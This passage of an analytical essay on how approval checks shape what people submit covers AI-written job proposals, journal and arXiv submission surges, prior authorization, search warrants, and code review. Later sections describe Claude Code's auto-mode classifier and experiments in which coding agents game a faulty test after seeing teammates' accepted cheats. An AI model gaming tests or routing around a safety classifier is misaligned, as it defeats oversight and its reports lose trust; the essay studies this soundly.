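| Rise in the chance of a five-star finish for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

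Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Workers wrote more tailored proposals than usual when they spent longer on an application, and those who spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, the time a worker spent still predicted a five-star finish almost as well, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. In April 2023, the site added a tool that writes proposals with AI. Among proposals from this tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring, on average.

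Proposal scores varied more than before, but employers trusted the differences less. The number of applications more than doubled, while employers, judging by their clicks, considered about 17 per job, up from 12.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of making proposals easier to write, because AI may also have made programmers more productive or changed which jobs employers outsource. The ratings also cover only hired workers. Galdin and Silbert therefore used data from before ChatGPT to model the market, and simulated what would happen if writing took no effort and employers learned nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Reputation, country and speed of response explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, so employers had little besides price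 to judge workers by, and able workers lost out because they tended to need higher pay.

Nobody has observed that change in who gets hired. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still valued tailoring more than half as much as they had before. Simulated employers gained slightly, by less than 1 percent, because a 5 percent fall in average pay more than made up for hiring less able workers. An insurer that could no longer recognise careful requests would still pay full price for the unnecessary scans it approved.

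### When AI helps the expert more

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) report a 2023 experiment in which 343 people wrote pitches, either as job candidates in data science or consulting or as entrepreneurs in retail or education. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience in those fields read the pitches, usually eight each. These readers knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, and estimated the chance that each writer had real experience in the field.

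With ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors were 4 to 9 percent larger, depending on the measure. They liked the pitches slightly better but didn't think more of them came from experts. In both conditions, they put the average chance that a pitch came from an expert at 45 percent, when the true share was half. But ChatGPT made it harder for them to tell who the experts were, and they were willing to pay $2.10 to $2.40 more per pitch for a background check or market research.

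The loss is modest, and when measured by average squared error, the simplest measure, it could be random variation. But the evaluators weren't very accurate to begin with. Across all the pitches, they gave a probability above 60 percent for 36 percent of the experts' pitches and 32 percent of everyone else's.

The effect of AI depends on whom it helps most. In the model that Cowgill and colleagues use, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI and some random noise. The share of the differences in expertise that a reader can work out from the pitch is then

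(V + C)² / [V·(V + A + 2C + N)]

V is how much expertise varies between writers, A is how much the boost from AI varies, and N is the noise. C is the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts gain more from AI and negative if novices do. Without AI, A and C are zero. The table uses the study's example values, where V and N are 1 and A is 2.

| | C | Share a reader can work out |
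|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 50% |
| AI helps novices more | −0.5 | 8% |
| AI's help has nothing to do with expertise | 0 | 25% |
| AI helps experts somewhat more | 0.62 | 50% |
| AI helps experts much more | 1 | 67% |

Pitches become less informative even when the amount AI helps a writer is unrelated to their expertise, because a good pitch may only mean that AI helped its writer a lot. Readers are better off than they were without AI only if experts gain a good deal more from it than novices.

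This may have happened with writers from countries where English isn't the main language, such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea. Someone who has worked in education for years may know the English names of the software schools use, and so can guide and correct ChatGPT in a way that a novice with weak English can't. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more.

The typical squared error rose by about 19 percent for writers from English-speaking countries and fell by about 16 percent for the others. That difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in how uncertain the evaluators were, a second measure, could be due to chance. The evidence that AI improved accuracy for anyone is therefore fairly weak. ChatGPT also raised ratings less for writers from non-English-speaking countries, which the model doesn't predict.

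Reviewers may also give little weight to the parts of a request that AI improves. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get those applicants more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

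Employers can also respond by checking more. *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* (Bagga and Mann, 2026) presents a model in which firms that receive more applications spend more on screening and become choosier. In the model, some workers find jobs about as fast as before, while others stay unemployed for much longer. Bagga and Mann also used the results of the ChatGPT experiment to estimate the effects of AI, and found that less informative applications offset about half of the fall in the cost of applying.

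AI could make medical requests more or less informative, depending on the tool. Software that collects findings from a patient's record mostly helps doctors who have examined the patient and written down what they found. A chatbot that turns two vague sentences into a convincing history may be most helpful to doctors who have little to report.

### More papers, same editors

Academic journals are further along, because authors have been sending them AI-written papers for several years. Submissions to Organization Science, a management journal, have risen by 42 percent since ChatGPT's release, according to *More Versus Better, Part III*, an essay by the journal's task force on AI. Most of the increase came from papers with a lot of AI-generated text. The task force wrote in an editorial, *More Versus Better* (2026), that AI and the pressure to publish were pushing the field towards "more rather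 than better research".

Newport's *Easy is Overrated* reports that editors desk-rejected (turned down without sending to reviewers) nearly 70 percent of papers that relied heavily on AI and 44 percent of those written without it. The editors didn't know how much AI each author had used, because a task force measured it afterwards. Carrigan's *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published* quotes an editorial reporting that only 3.2 percent of papers with at least 70 percent AI text were later invited to revise and resubmit, compared with more than three times that share of papers with little AI text.

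Editors seem to reject much of the increase before it reaches reviewers. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 papers and now receives 142, and the extra 42 all rely heavily on AI. At the rates above, desk rejections rise from 44 to about 73, and the number of papers sent to reviewers rises from 56 to about 69. Reviewers then have 23 percent more work, and editors have 42 percent more papers to screen.

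The editors thought the papers with a lot of AI text were worse on average, which fits the idea that the work of writing used to keep weak papers from being submitted. This doesn't prove that AI makes a given paper worse. Researchers who write weaker papers may use AI more, or AI may let them finish papers they would once have abandoned.

In the Pennsylvania food-stamp experiment, by contrast, easier paperwork didn't clearly raise the refusal rate. One reason may be that a food-stamp office checks facts such as income, which a better-written form doesn't change.

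### arXiv sets a limit

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before any journal has reviewed them. Its moderators do a lighter check than a journal's reviewers. It received 248,823 submissions in 2024 and 284,486 in 2025, according to Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*. By September 2026 the monthly figure had reached 40,363, nearly double that of two years earlier, as Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, reports.

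On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It said it hoped authors would "curate and submit only their best work".

The limit may reduce submissions less than it seems. It doesn't affect someone who posts one paper a month, and co-authors can probably take turns, so a group of four could still post eight. Even a clear fall in submissions wouldn't show whether researchers were holding back their weaker papers.

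Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a journal whose submissions tripled in a year, said that many people had sent it four to six papers within a week or two. It introduced its own submission limit in July 2026. Researchers have less reason to be selective when papers are easier to produce, and a limit restores some of that reason because sending one paper uses up a chance to send another.

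### Software that prepares insurance requests

The closest medical evidence comes from radiotherapy at Northwell, a large health network in New York. In *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*, Chen, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) studied software that follows fixed rules and doesn't use AI. When a doctor orders treatment, the software identifies the patient's insurer and collects the documents and details the insurer wants. It shows staff what is missing and whether the request seems to meet the insurer's policy. Three centres began using it one after another from August 2023.

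Insurers initially refused 2.6 percent of the 2,403 requests that went through the software, compared with 7.6 percent of 4,148 earlier cases without it. The median wait for approval fell from 4.2 to 2.8 working days, though one in ten requests to some insurers still took about three weeks. How often doctors chose each of the main types of radiotherapy did not change significantly. The seven doctors who answered a survey raised their average rating for ease from 1 to 4 out of 5.

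At least one author is affiliated with Siris Medical, which makes the software. The comparison with historical cases is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the insurers may have changed their rules in the meantime. The main academic centre, where refusals fell most, supplied 35 percent of the historical cases but 60 percent of the later ones. With the old mix of centres, the later refusal rate would have been about 3.4 percent, so the change in mix explains only a small part of the fall.

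If doctors chose the same treatments and insurers refused far fewer of them, most of the earlier refusals were probably about paperwork. For those patients, the old process delayed care without improving it. But the study compared only broad types of treatment, so it could have missed smaller changes, such as a doctor choosing fewer sessions to satisfy an insurer.

It also couldn't show whether doctors put more patients forward. Suppose a practice used to propose radiotherapy for 1,000 patients a year, and easier paperwork led it to propose the same mix of treatments for 1,100. Refusals could fall and the choice of treatments would look unchanged, as they did at Northwell. The extra 100 patients might or might not have needed radiotherapy all along. A large increase seems less likely in cancer care than for back scans, since few doctors would suggest radiation just because the form had become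 easy.

The software could also make a doctor's approval rate less informative. Some reformers want insurers to exempt doctors from review if their requests almost always succeed. If every practice bought software like this, a high approval rate might only mean that a doctor's office had good software.

### AI on both sides

In research publishing, some reviewers now use AI too, and more than 30 percent of reviews at Organization Science show some AI involvement. Publishing as a whole also appears to have become worse at picking good papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of research on AI in writing and judging papers, describes a study by Knight of 18,787 submissions. Knight estimates that submissions grew by 59 percent a year after ChatGPT, up from 25 percent before, and that acceptance became a weaker predictor of a paper's later citations. These estimates can't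 separate the effects of AI-written papers, AI-assisted reviews and overworked reviewers.

Papers are already easy to produce in bulk. In a demonstration that the same review describes, AI generated three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each. None was similar enough to any single source to trigger a warning from similarity-checking software, so a journal that relied on that software to catch recycled work would have missed them.

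Automated reviewers trained on past decisions could also misjudge new requests. Achim cites research by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that more sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers written by people, but a worse chance among papers written with AI. An AI reviewer that had learned from older papers to reward sophisticated writing would now favour some of the weaker new papers. The mortgage models had a similar problem when they relied on credit scores after lenders had stopped asking about jobs.

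Journals have a strong reason to automate anyway. In data from a major submission system, which Achim also cites, the share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over about the same period, so reviewers probably agreed to at least as many reviews as before, but editors had to send about twice as many invitations for each one.

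In Achim's model, making papers easier to write can do damage even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. The editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good the researcher is. Asking for ambitious papers helps separate strong researchers from weak ones, who find such papers harder to imitate. As AI makes imitation easier, the editor has to ask for still more ambitious papers. But reviewers have to check everything the editor asks for, and eventually they don't have enough time. The editor then has to treat strong and weak researchers more alike, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. Reviewers who volunteer because they want to contribute to science respond by offering less time.

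The model is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how close journals are to this point. In the model, if the editor could observe quality directly, making papers easier to write would not reduce the amount of knowledge that reviewers confirm, and might increase it. Tools that make claims quicker to check also help. For an insurer, this suggests using an AI that compares a request with the laboratory's own results, rather than one that grades how convincing the request sounds.

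## Does the same hold for checks on officials, engineers and AI agents?

Police officers, intelligence agencies, software engineers and AI agents also need approval from reviewers who rarely refuse. Hidden selection is possible in each case, but its extent depends on how burdensome it is to ask and how much a refusal would hurt the requester.

| | Who asks | Cost of asking | Cost of a refusal | Has anyone observed the requests not made? |
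|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrants in Utah | Police officers | Filling in an online form | Rewriting the request, or losing a judge's trust | Partly: officers described holding some back |
| US surveillance court | Government lawyers | Writing a detailed application | Embarrassment in front of judges they will meet again | No |
| Software change boards | Engineers | Mostly waiting | Rework and more waiting | No, but changes become larger and less frequent |
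| Permission prompts | An AI agent that writes code | Almost nothing | Trying another way | No |

### Search warrants in three minutes

American police usually need a warrant from a judge to search a home. The officer swears to a written account of the facts, and the judge decides whether it gives good enough reason to expect evidence of a crime. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) covers about 33,500 applications that officers in Utah submitted online between 2017 and 2020. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93 percent the first time and 98 percent eventually. Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, and more than a tenth took a minute or less.

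Officers' own accounts give some direct evidence of hidden selection. Several told the researchers which judges they preferred to avoid, and recalled waiting to submit a request until a more favourable judge came on duty. Even within the same district, some judges approved nearly every request and others less than 80 percent. If officers save their weakest requests for lenient judges, the real difference in strictness is larger than these figures suggest, because the strict judges refuse more requests even though the ones they see are stronger. But an officer who waits for a lenient judge still gets the warrant, so waiting may affect which judge approves a weak request more than whether an officer submits it.

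The rival explanation is that judges barely read the requests. After allowing for other differences between requests, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that an extra 600 words added only about a minute to a judge's review. Most adults read about 238 words a minute. Judges can reasonably skip standard passages, but in the requests they approved within a minute, the facts alone had a median length of 438 words. An ordinary reader would need nearly two minutes to read that much, and the median review of these requests took 43 seconds.

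The researchers also read 231 approved applications and found several with very thin justifications. In one, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two suspects without explaining what the DNA had to do with the gun. The researchers couldn't compare the approved applications with refused ones because the state deletes refused applications within months.

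Both explanations are probably partly right. Judges refuse 6 percent of first attempts and differ a lot from each other, so they aren't all approving everything unread. But three minutes is probably too short to read every request carefully. Officers may also prepare their requests well because a trial court can later throw out evidence from a bad search. The judge who approves a request could then get credit for caution that the trial court caused.

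Tech Policy Press' *Electronic warrants undermine our rights* describes how officers once had to travel to a courthouse and answer a judge's questions to get a warrant, and argues that this effort discouraged weak requests and was "a feature, not a bug". In Utah, warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020. The increase is weak evidence that making requests easier leads to more of them, because Utah's online system had existed since 2008, officers had more digital evidence to look for, and a 2019 state law required warrants for more kinds of electronic records.

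Judges also reviewed warrant requests quickly before the internet. In a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds. If the old process deterred weak requests, preparing the request and travelling to the judge may have deterred them as much as the judge's scrutiny did.

That effort had a serious drawback, because an officer who finds it too hard to ask for a warrant may search without one. Utah built its online system after the state's highest court accepted a warrantless search in a case where evidence of alcohol in the blood would have disappeared while officers applied. Some of the later requests may therefore be for searches that police would once have carried out without asking. Doctors have less opportunity to bypass review, because an insurer can refuse to pay a doctor who skips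 the form. Making it easier for police to ask can bring more searches under review, even if it also leads to weaker requests.

### A court that refused 11 requests in 33 years

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether American agencies may carry out surveillance for intelligence purposes. Between 1979 and 2012, agencies made 33,900 requests and the court refused 11. Clarke (2014) argues in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that this approval rate of 99.97 percent is not evidence of neglect, because agencies have little reason to spend time on requests they expect to lose.

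Government lawyers are unusually well placed to predict the court's decision because they deal with the court constantly and it tells them how it is leaning before they file a final application. A staff lawyer analyses the draft, the judge on duty makes a preliminary decision, and the staff lawyer passes this on to the government. The government can then add information, change the request or drop it. The court can therefore turn down almost any request before the final application is filed.

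Over three months in 2013, the court's presiding judge found that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters. According to Lawfare, a website about national security law, the official record for that year shows 1,588 government requests for electronic surveillance, of which the court refused none and modified 34, or about 2 percent. The two counts cover different periods and kinds of request, but much of the gap probably comes from changes that the government made before its final application.

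The figure is better evidence of scrutiny than the approval rate, even though the presiding judge had an interest in showing that the court was doing its job. But the figure doesn't show how many requests agencies never drafted. A preliminary answer could even make agencies bolder, because it lets them try a doubtful request without risking a formal refusal.

Clarke points out that other American courts approve almost as large a share of requests when they hear only one side. They approved 99.93 percent of 50,419 requests for ordinary wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. Clarke accepts that critics could credibly call those courts rubber stamps too. Defendants can at least challenge an ordinary wiretap if prosecutors use it at trial, whereas the targets of intelligence surveillance rarely get that chance.

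### The best case for removing a checkpoint

Many companies require a board or senior manager outside the engineering team to approve software changes before release. sysdesign-wiki, a website of notes on software design, quotes the UK's financial regulator as finding that such boards approved more than 90 percent of major changes, and that some had rejected none in 2019. sysdesign-wiki concludes that a board which approves everything can't be screening out risky changes, but engineers may have held back or improved those changes before the board's review.

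DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a Google research programme on software development, provides better evidence. DORA looked at how often changes caused failures after release. If boards discouraged bad changes, companies with boards should have had fewer failures, even if the boards never refused anything. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower failure rate.

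DORA found support for the idea that slow approval makes releases riskier. If every release means a long wait, engineers save up their changes and release many at once. The review then affects the size of requests as well as their number.

Suppose engineers make 100 small edits and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a failure. If they release the edits separately, about 2 percent of releases fail. If they combine them into five releases of 20 edits, each release has about a 33 percent chance of failing (1 − 0.98²⁰), and the edit responsible is harder to find. The edits are no worse, but a smaller share of releases succeed.

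The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about DORA's finding. Suppose a board makes engineers more careful, which halves each edit's chance of causing a failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. If edits are released in groups of 20, about 18 percent of releases would still fail, compared with 2 percent of single-edit releases without a board. The board would look harmful even though it had made each edit safer. DORA also notes that companies often add approvals after their software becomes unreliable, so some of the failures may have led to the boards rather than resulted from them.

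Even so, this is probably the strongest case for removing a review that approves nearly everything. Boards cause delay, their members may not understand the code, and engineers often have to repair their own failures, which gives them a reason to be careful even without a board. DORA recommends review by a colleague during development, along with automatic tests and monitoring, so engineers would still expect someone to look at their work.

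### When an AI reviews the code

On some software projects, an AI now comments on each proposed change, called a pull request. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), Xu, Medappa and Tunc studied what happened when GitHub, a website where programmers share code, introduced such a reviewer in February 2025. The AI gives quick feedback, but a person still decides whether to accept each change.

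People submitted about 8 percent more pull requests at first, and fewer later. Their pull requests became smaller, with about 14 percent less code and a third fewer files. If the 8 and 14 percent figures applied at the same time, reviewers would have had about 7 percent less code from people to check, but spread over more pull requests. Submissions from automated accounts rose by about 5 percent and became larger. Most of these accounts followed fixed rules, so AI agents can't explain much of that rise.

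Human pull requests took less time to review and accept than before, while those from automated accounts took longer. Contributors seem to have adapted to the new AI reviewer even though it couldn't approve or refuse anything. This may be because an AI gives clearer comments on small, tidy changes, or because some people moved their larger changes to automated accounts.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite change in size at a software company where AI also wrote most of the code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed. They reached the target ten months later, and the additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and people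 increasingly approved changes without comment.

However, engineers didn't undo changes more often, so the lighter human review doesn't seem to have let in many more serious mistakes that anyone noticed. This is a good result for automated review, but it doesn't show how automating review affected what engineers submitted. They had a target to meet and a tool that made code easier to write, so they would probably have submitted more under any kind of review.

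It is too early to say whether AI generally makes software changes larger or smaller. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies disagree about the size of AI-written pull requests, even though many use the same data. AI review also hasn't clearly eased reviewers' workload. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of work than those who hadn't, though overworked developers may be more likely to try it.

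### An agent that doesn't mind asking

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. In the past, it normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

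Anthropic thinks many users were approving commands without reading them, partly because users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposed for a whole task. This shows that users are willing to refuse, but rejecting a bad plan also prevents the commands that would have followed from it. A user who has already fixed the plan has less reason to refuse each step, so selection rather than fatigue may explain some of the difference between the rejection rates for plans and commands.

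In auto mode, software decides whether to allow an action, instead of the user. Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. For most other actions, an AI classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons about it more carefully. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

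In an early test, this system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic later paid 1,053 people to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5 percent of the time.

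Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. Even so, the gap is large enough that auto mode is probably safer than an inattentive user. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

The test used the same commands for people and software, so it couldn't show whether the change affects what agents try to do. An agent doesn't tire of asking as a doctor's office does, and after a refusal it usually needs to make only one more attempt. It stops and turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Under the submission rule, an agent that loses nothing when it is refused should try every action.

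Claude doesn't try every action available to it, because its training and instructions also influence what it does. When the classifier blocks a command, it returns an instruction to find a safer approach and not to look for a way around the block. Whether this works depends on how the agent has learned to respond to such instructions, since the block itself causes the agent little trouble.

The user does get tired, so much of the hidden selection happens when people choose which tasks to give an agent. Someone who must approve every command has to stay nearby, and may keep a long or risky task for themselves. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes leaving three or four sessions running at once, but he goes back to approving actions himself when Claude reviews other people's code for him. Among business customers, people who use auto mode complete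 about 25 percent more pull requests, although the keenest users may have adopted it first.

The test results give a rough idea of how much more delegation would cancel out the safety gain. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. People like these testers would lose that gain only if they delegated so much more work that their agents produced almost eight times as many dangerous commands. A careful user who caught 80 percent of dangerous commands when approving manually would lose it with less than twice as many.

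Frequent prompts also led many people to avoid the check, as slow warrants may have led police to do. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. Auto mode ignores the broadest exceptions users have set up, so for these people it adds a check where there had been none.

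### After a teammate cheats

An agent can also learn what to expect from a reviewer by seeing how the reviewer treated other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its answer was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code that targeted the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

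In some experiments, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the check had accepted it. The table combines several experiments with the same model, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
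| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. About a third of the agents that saw its decisions still cheated, so accurate refusals weren't enough to stop the cheating from spreading.

Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy a cheat. They may take its acceptance as permission, and any cheat that works gives them a method they might not have thought of. Rejecting the cheat removes the apparent permission but leaves the method in the record. Similarly, a doctor who hears that an insurer refused a colleague's exaggerated request may learn that exaggerating is risky, but also how to word such a request.

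Vaid's results are also fairly direct evidence that an agent's expectations about a review can change what it submits, even before it has seen any cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such statement.

The experiments are weaker evidence about whether the prospect of refusal can deter agents. When the check was automatic, even a correct program failed the faulty test and was rejected. In Becker's terms, cheating therefore offered a possible gain and no extra penalty, because honest code would have been rejected anyway. A doctor's honest request usually has a good chance of approval, so the doctor has more to lose by exaggerating.

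The agents also didn't learn over months from having requests refused, as a doctor's office can. The models' training didn't continue during Vaid's experiments, so the results can't show whether repeated refusals during training would make an agent more honest or better at hiding its cheating. The experiments also didn't compare agents that expected a careful reviewer with agents that expected none, so they didn't measure a sentinel effect.

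Part of the effect carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so most of the influence disappeared with the conversation. In another experiment, with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second, so the task matters a lot.

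Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task involved programming with a faulty test. But agents can also start the spread of cheating themselves. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which one agent in a group of 100 found a flaw in the grading system and others copied its exploit within half an hour.

A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating much more when it came before the check had approved anything. When the record didn't show whether the check had accepted the cheat, a warning in the team's chat cut the share of cheaters from 64 to 21 percent. Once the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite the warning.

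Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may be part of the reason. But the ranking may depend on the task. Another study Vaid cites found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

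## How can one test a review before automating it, and what can replace its hidden effects?

To measure hidden selection, an organisation has to start counting requests before it changes the review, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards what people used to ask for. The most useful figure is the number of requests per eligible person, such as requests for back scans per 1,000 patients with back pain. Without it, an insurer that sees requests rise by 30 percent can't tell whether the number of patients rose by as much.

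Extra requests are more worrying when they come from a few clinics that own scanners than when they come from small practices that rarely asked before. The insurer should keep the first and last versions of each request, along with any requests that doctors withdraw. Otherwise, a request that a doctor changed after a nurse's questions will look like an ordinary approval.

*Prior Authorization of Medication and Its Influence on Provider Behavior* (Salzbrenner, Scheier and Qiu, 2025) reports that some doctors avoid the review by changing what they prescribe. The insurer could look for this by checking its payment records for extra use of drugs that don't need approval. It should also follow patients' later health and have independent doctors read a random sample of cases, including patients for whom nobody requested anything. Without that sample, it can't tell whether the requests that were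 never made would have been justified.

Testing an AI on past requests is worth doing, since an AI that fails on old requests is unlikely to do better on new ones. But, as in the example of world A, such a test doesn't measure changes in what people submit. To measure those, the insurer has to alter the review for some doctors and see what they submit.

### Changing one thing at a time

Under secret automatic approval, doctors fill in the usual form and expect the usual check, but the insurer approves every request, as in New York's sham review. Any difference between this and the real review comes from the real review's refusals.

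If the insurer tells a group that approval is automatic but keeps the form, it removes both refusals and deterrence. Comparing this group with the one that isn't told about the automatic approval shows the effect of deterrence.

To measure how the effort and delay of asking affect requests, the insurer can make requests easier and faster while the same reviewers apply the same standard. For example, software could fill in the form from the patient's record. The insurer should tell doctors that people still make the decisions, since doctors might otherwise take a quick answer as a sign that nobody had read the request.

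A staggered introduction makes the whole change at some sites before others. It measures the total effect and how that effect develops, but doesn't divide it into parts. The order of the sites should be random. Medicare began its ambulance reviews in the states that used the most rides, so *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* had to use matching and statistical adjustments for a fair comparison. It also predicted a smaller effect in the rest of the country, where fewer rides were improper.

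Suppose an insurer randomly divides its clinics into five groups. The table shows invented results per 1,000 patients with back pain.

| | Requests | Scans | Sound scans | Unsound scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current review | 100 | 95 | 88 | 7 |
| Secret automatic approval | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Announced automatic approval, same form | 118 | 118 | 92 | 26 |
| No form, same reviewers | 125 | 118 | 106 | 12 |
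| No form and no review | None needed | 150 | 112 | 38 |

Dropping the whole review adds 55 scans, of which refusals had prevented 5 (100 − 95), deterrence 18 (118 − 100) and the form 32 (150 − 118). Most of the scans the form had prevented were sound (20 of 32), but only 2 of the 18 that deterrence had prevented were sound.

The split depends on the order in which the insurer removes the parts. Dropping the form adds 32 scans if nobody checks requests, but only 23 if the reviewers stay. Doctors with weak requests have less reason to use an easier process when they still expect a refusal.

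The third and fourth groups both have 118 scans, but the fourth has 14 more sound scans and 14 fewer unsound ones, so this insurer should drop the form and keep the check. Counting only the total number of scans would make the two changes look equally good.

A real test would need more than about 2,400 patients in each group. At that size, the deterrence effect of 18 scans per 1,000 would be only twice its standard error, and patients at the same clinic tend to get similar treatment, which raises the number needed. Detecting the effect of refusals in the same way would take about 28,000 patients per group, but reviewers in the secret group can measure that effect directly by continuing to record which requests they would have refused.

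### Secrecy and slow learning

A secret test lets through some treatments that reviewers would have stopped, so a patient could have pointless surgery or radiation. The current review can also harm patients by refusing sound requests, which account for two of the five refusals in the example. Uncertainty about which does more harm is a good reason to run a test, but it doesn't justify unlimited deception. An insurer could exclude dangerous treatments from the test and let reviewers block any request that looked unsafe. It could also tell doctors beforehand that it will approve some weak requests at random, without saying which. The warning might slightly reduce deterrence, making the result less precise.

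Secret approval would be much harder to defend for search warrants, because the person whose home is searched gains nothing from the request and never agreed to a test. With AI agents, developers can run the test on an isolated computer where a dangerous command does no harm, but an agent that detects the test may behave differently.

The change also becomes harder to keep secret over time. A doctor's office that sends 200 requests a year would probably suspect something after about six months without a refusal. The insurer could hide the change for longer by overturning only half of the refusals. An office used to five refusals per 100 requests would then see two or three, and under the old review it would already have seen two or fewer by chance about 12 percent of the time.

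People may not hear about an announced change. When Texas exempted some doctors from prior authorization, insurers told them by post. Doctors who worked at several offices could easily miss the letter, and many had trouble finding out when their exemption began, according to a bill analysis on LegiPlex (2025). An announcement that doctors haven't read has the same effect as a secret approval, so the insurer should ask them what they believe about the review.

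Even a change that everyone knows about can take years to have its full effect. *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes a freelancing website that let workers state for free how much time they had for new jobs. At first, 45 percent claimed to have more than 30 hours a week, and employers found the information useful. Years later, 88.6 percent claimed it, and those workers accepted 37.9 percent of invitations, almost the same as the 37.8 percent among workers who said they were available "as needed". A test in the first few months would have missed this decline in the information's usefulness.

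### Six possible replacements

If a test shows that the old review had a useful hidden effect, the insurer can try to restore that effect without restoring the whole review.

| Replacement | What it can restore | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits after approval | The prospect of a check | People picked for an audit |
| Signed statements | Reluctance to lie | Almost nobody |
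| Waiting periods | A cost of asking | People with urgent needs |
| Fees | A cost of asking | People with little money |
| Quotas | A reason to choose the best requests | People with many sound requests |
| Exemptions for good records | A reason to avoid refusals | People without a long record, who still face the review |

Random audits suit an insurer like the one in the example, because they can deter unsound requests without making everyone fill in a form. Most of the money Medicare saved by auditing hospitals came from deterrence, as Shi found, even though hospitals only had to repay the money. Repayment alone can deter a clinic because it has already spent money on the treatment. If a clinic receives R for a scan that costs it C, and the chance of having to repay is d, an unsound scan loses money on average when

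d > (R − C) / R

A clinic that receives $400 for a scan that costs it $380 loses money on average if the chance of having to repay the $400 after an audit is above 5 percent. If the scan costs only $100, that chance has to exceed 75 percent, so the insurer would need a fine as well. An audit also comes too late to protect the patient.

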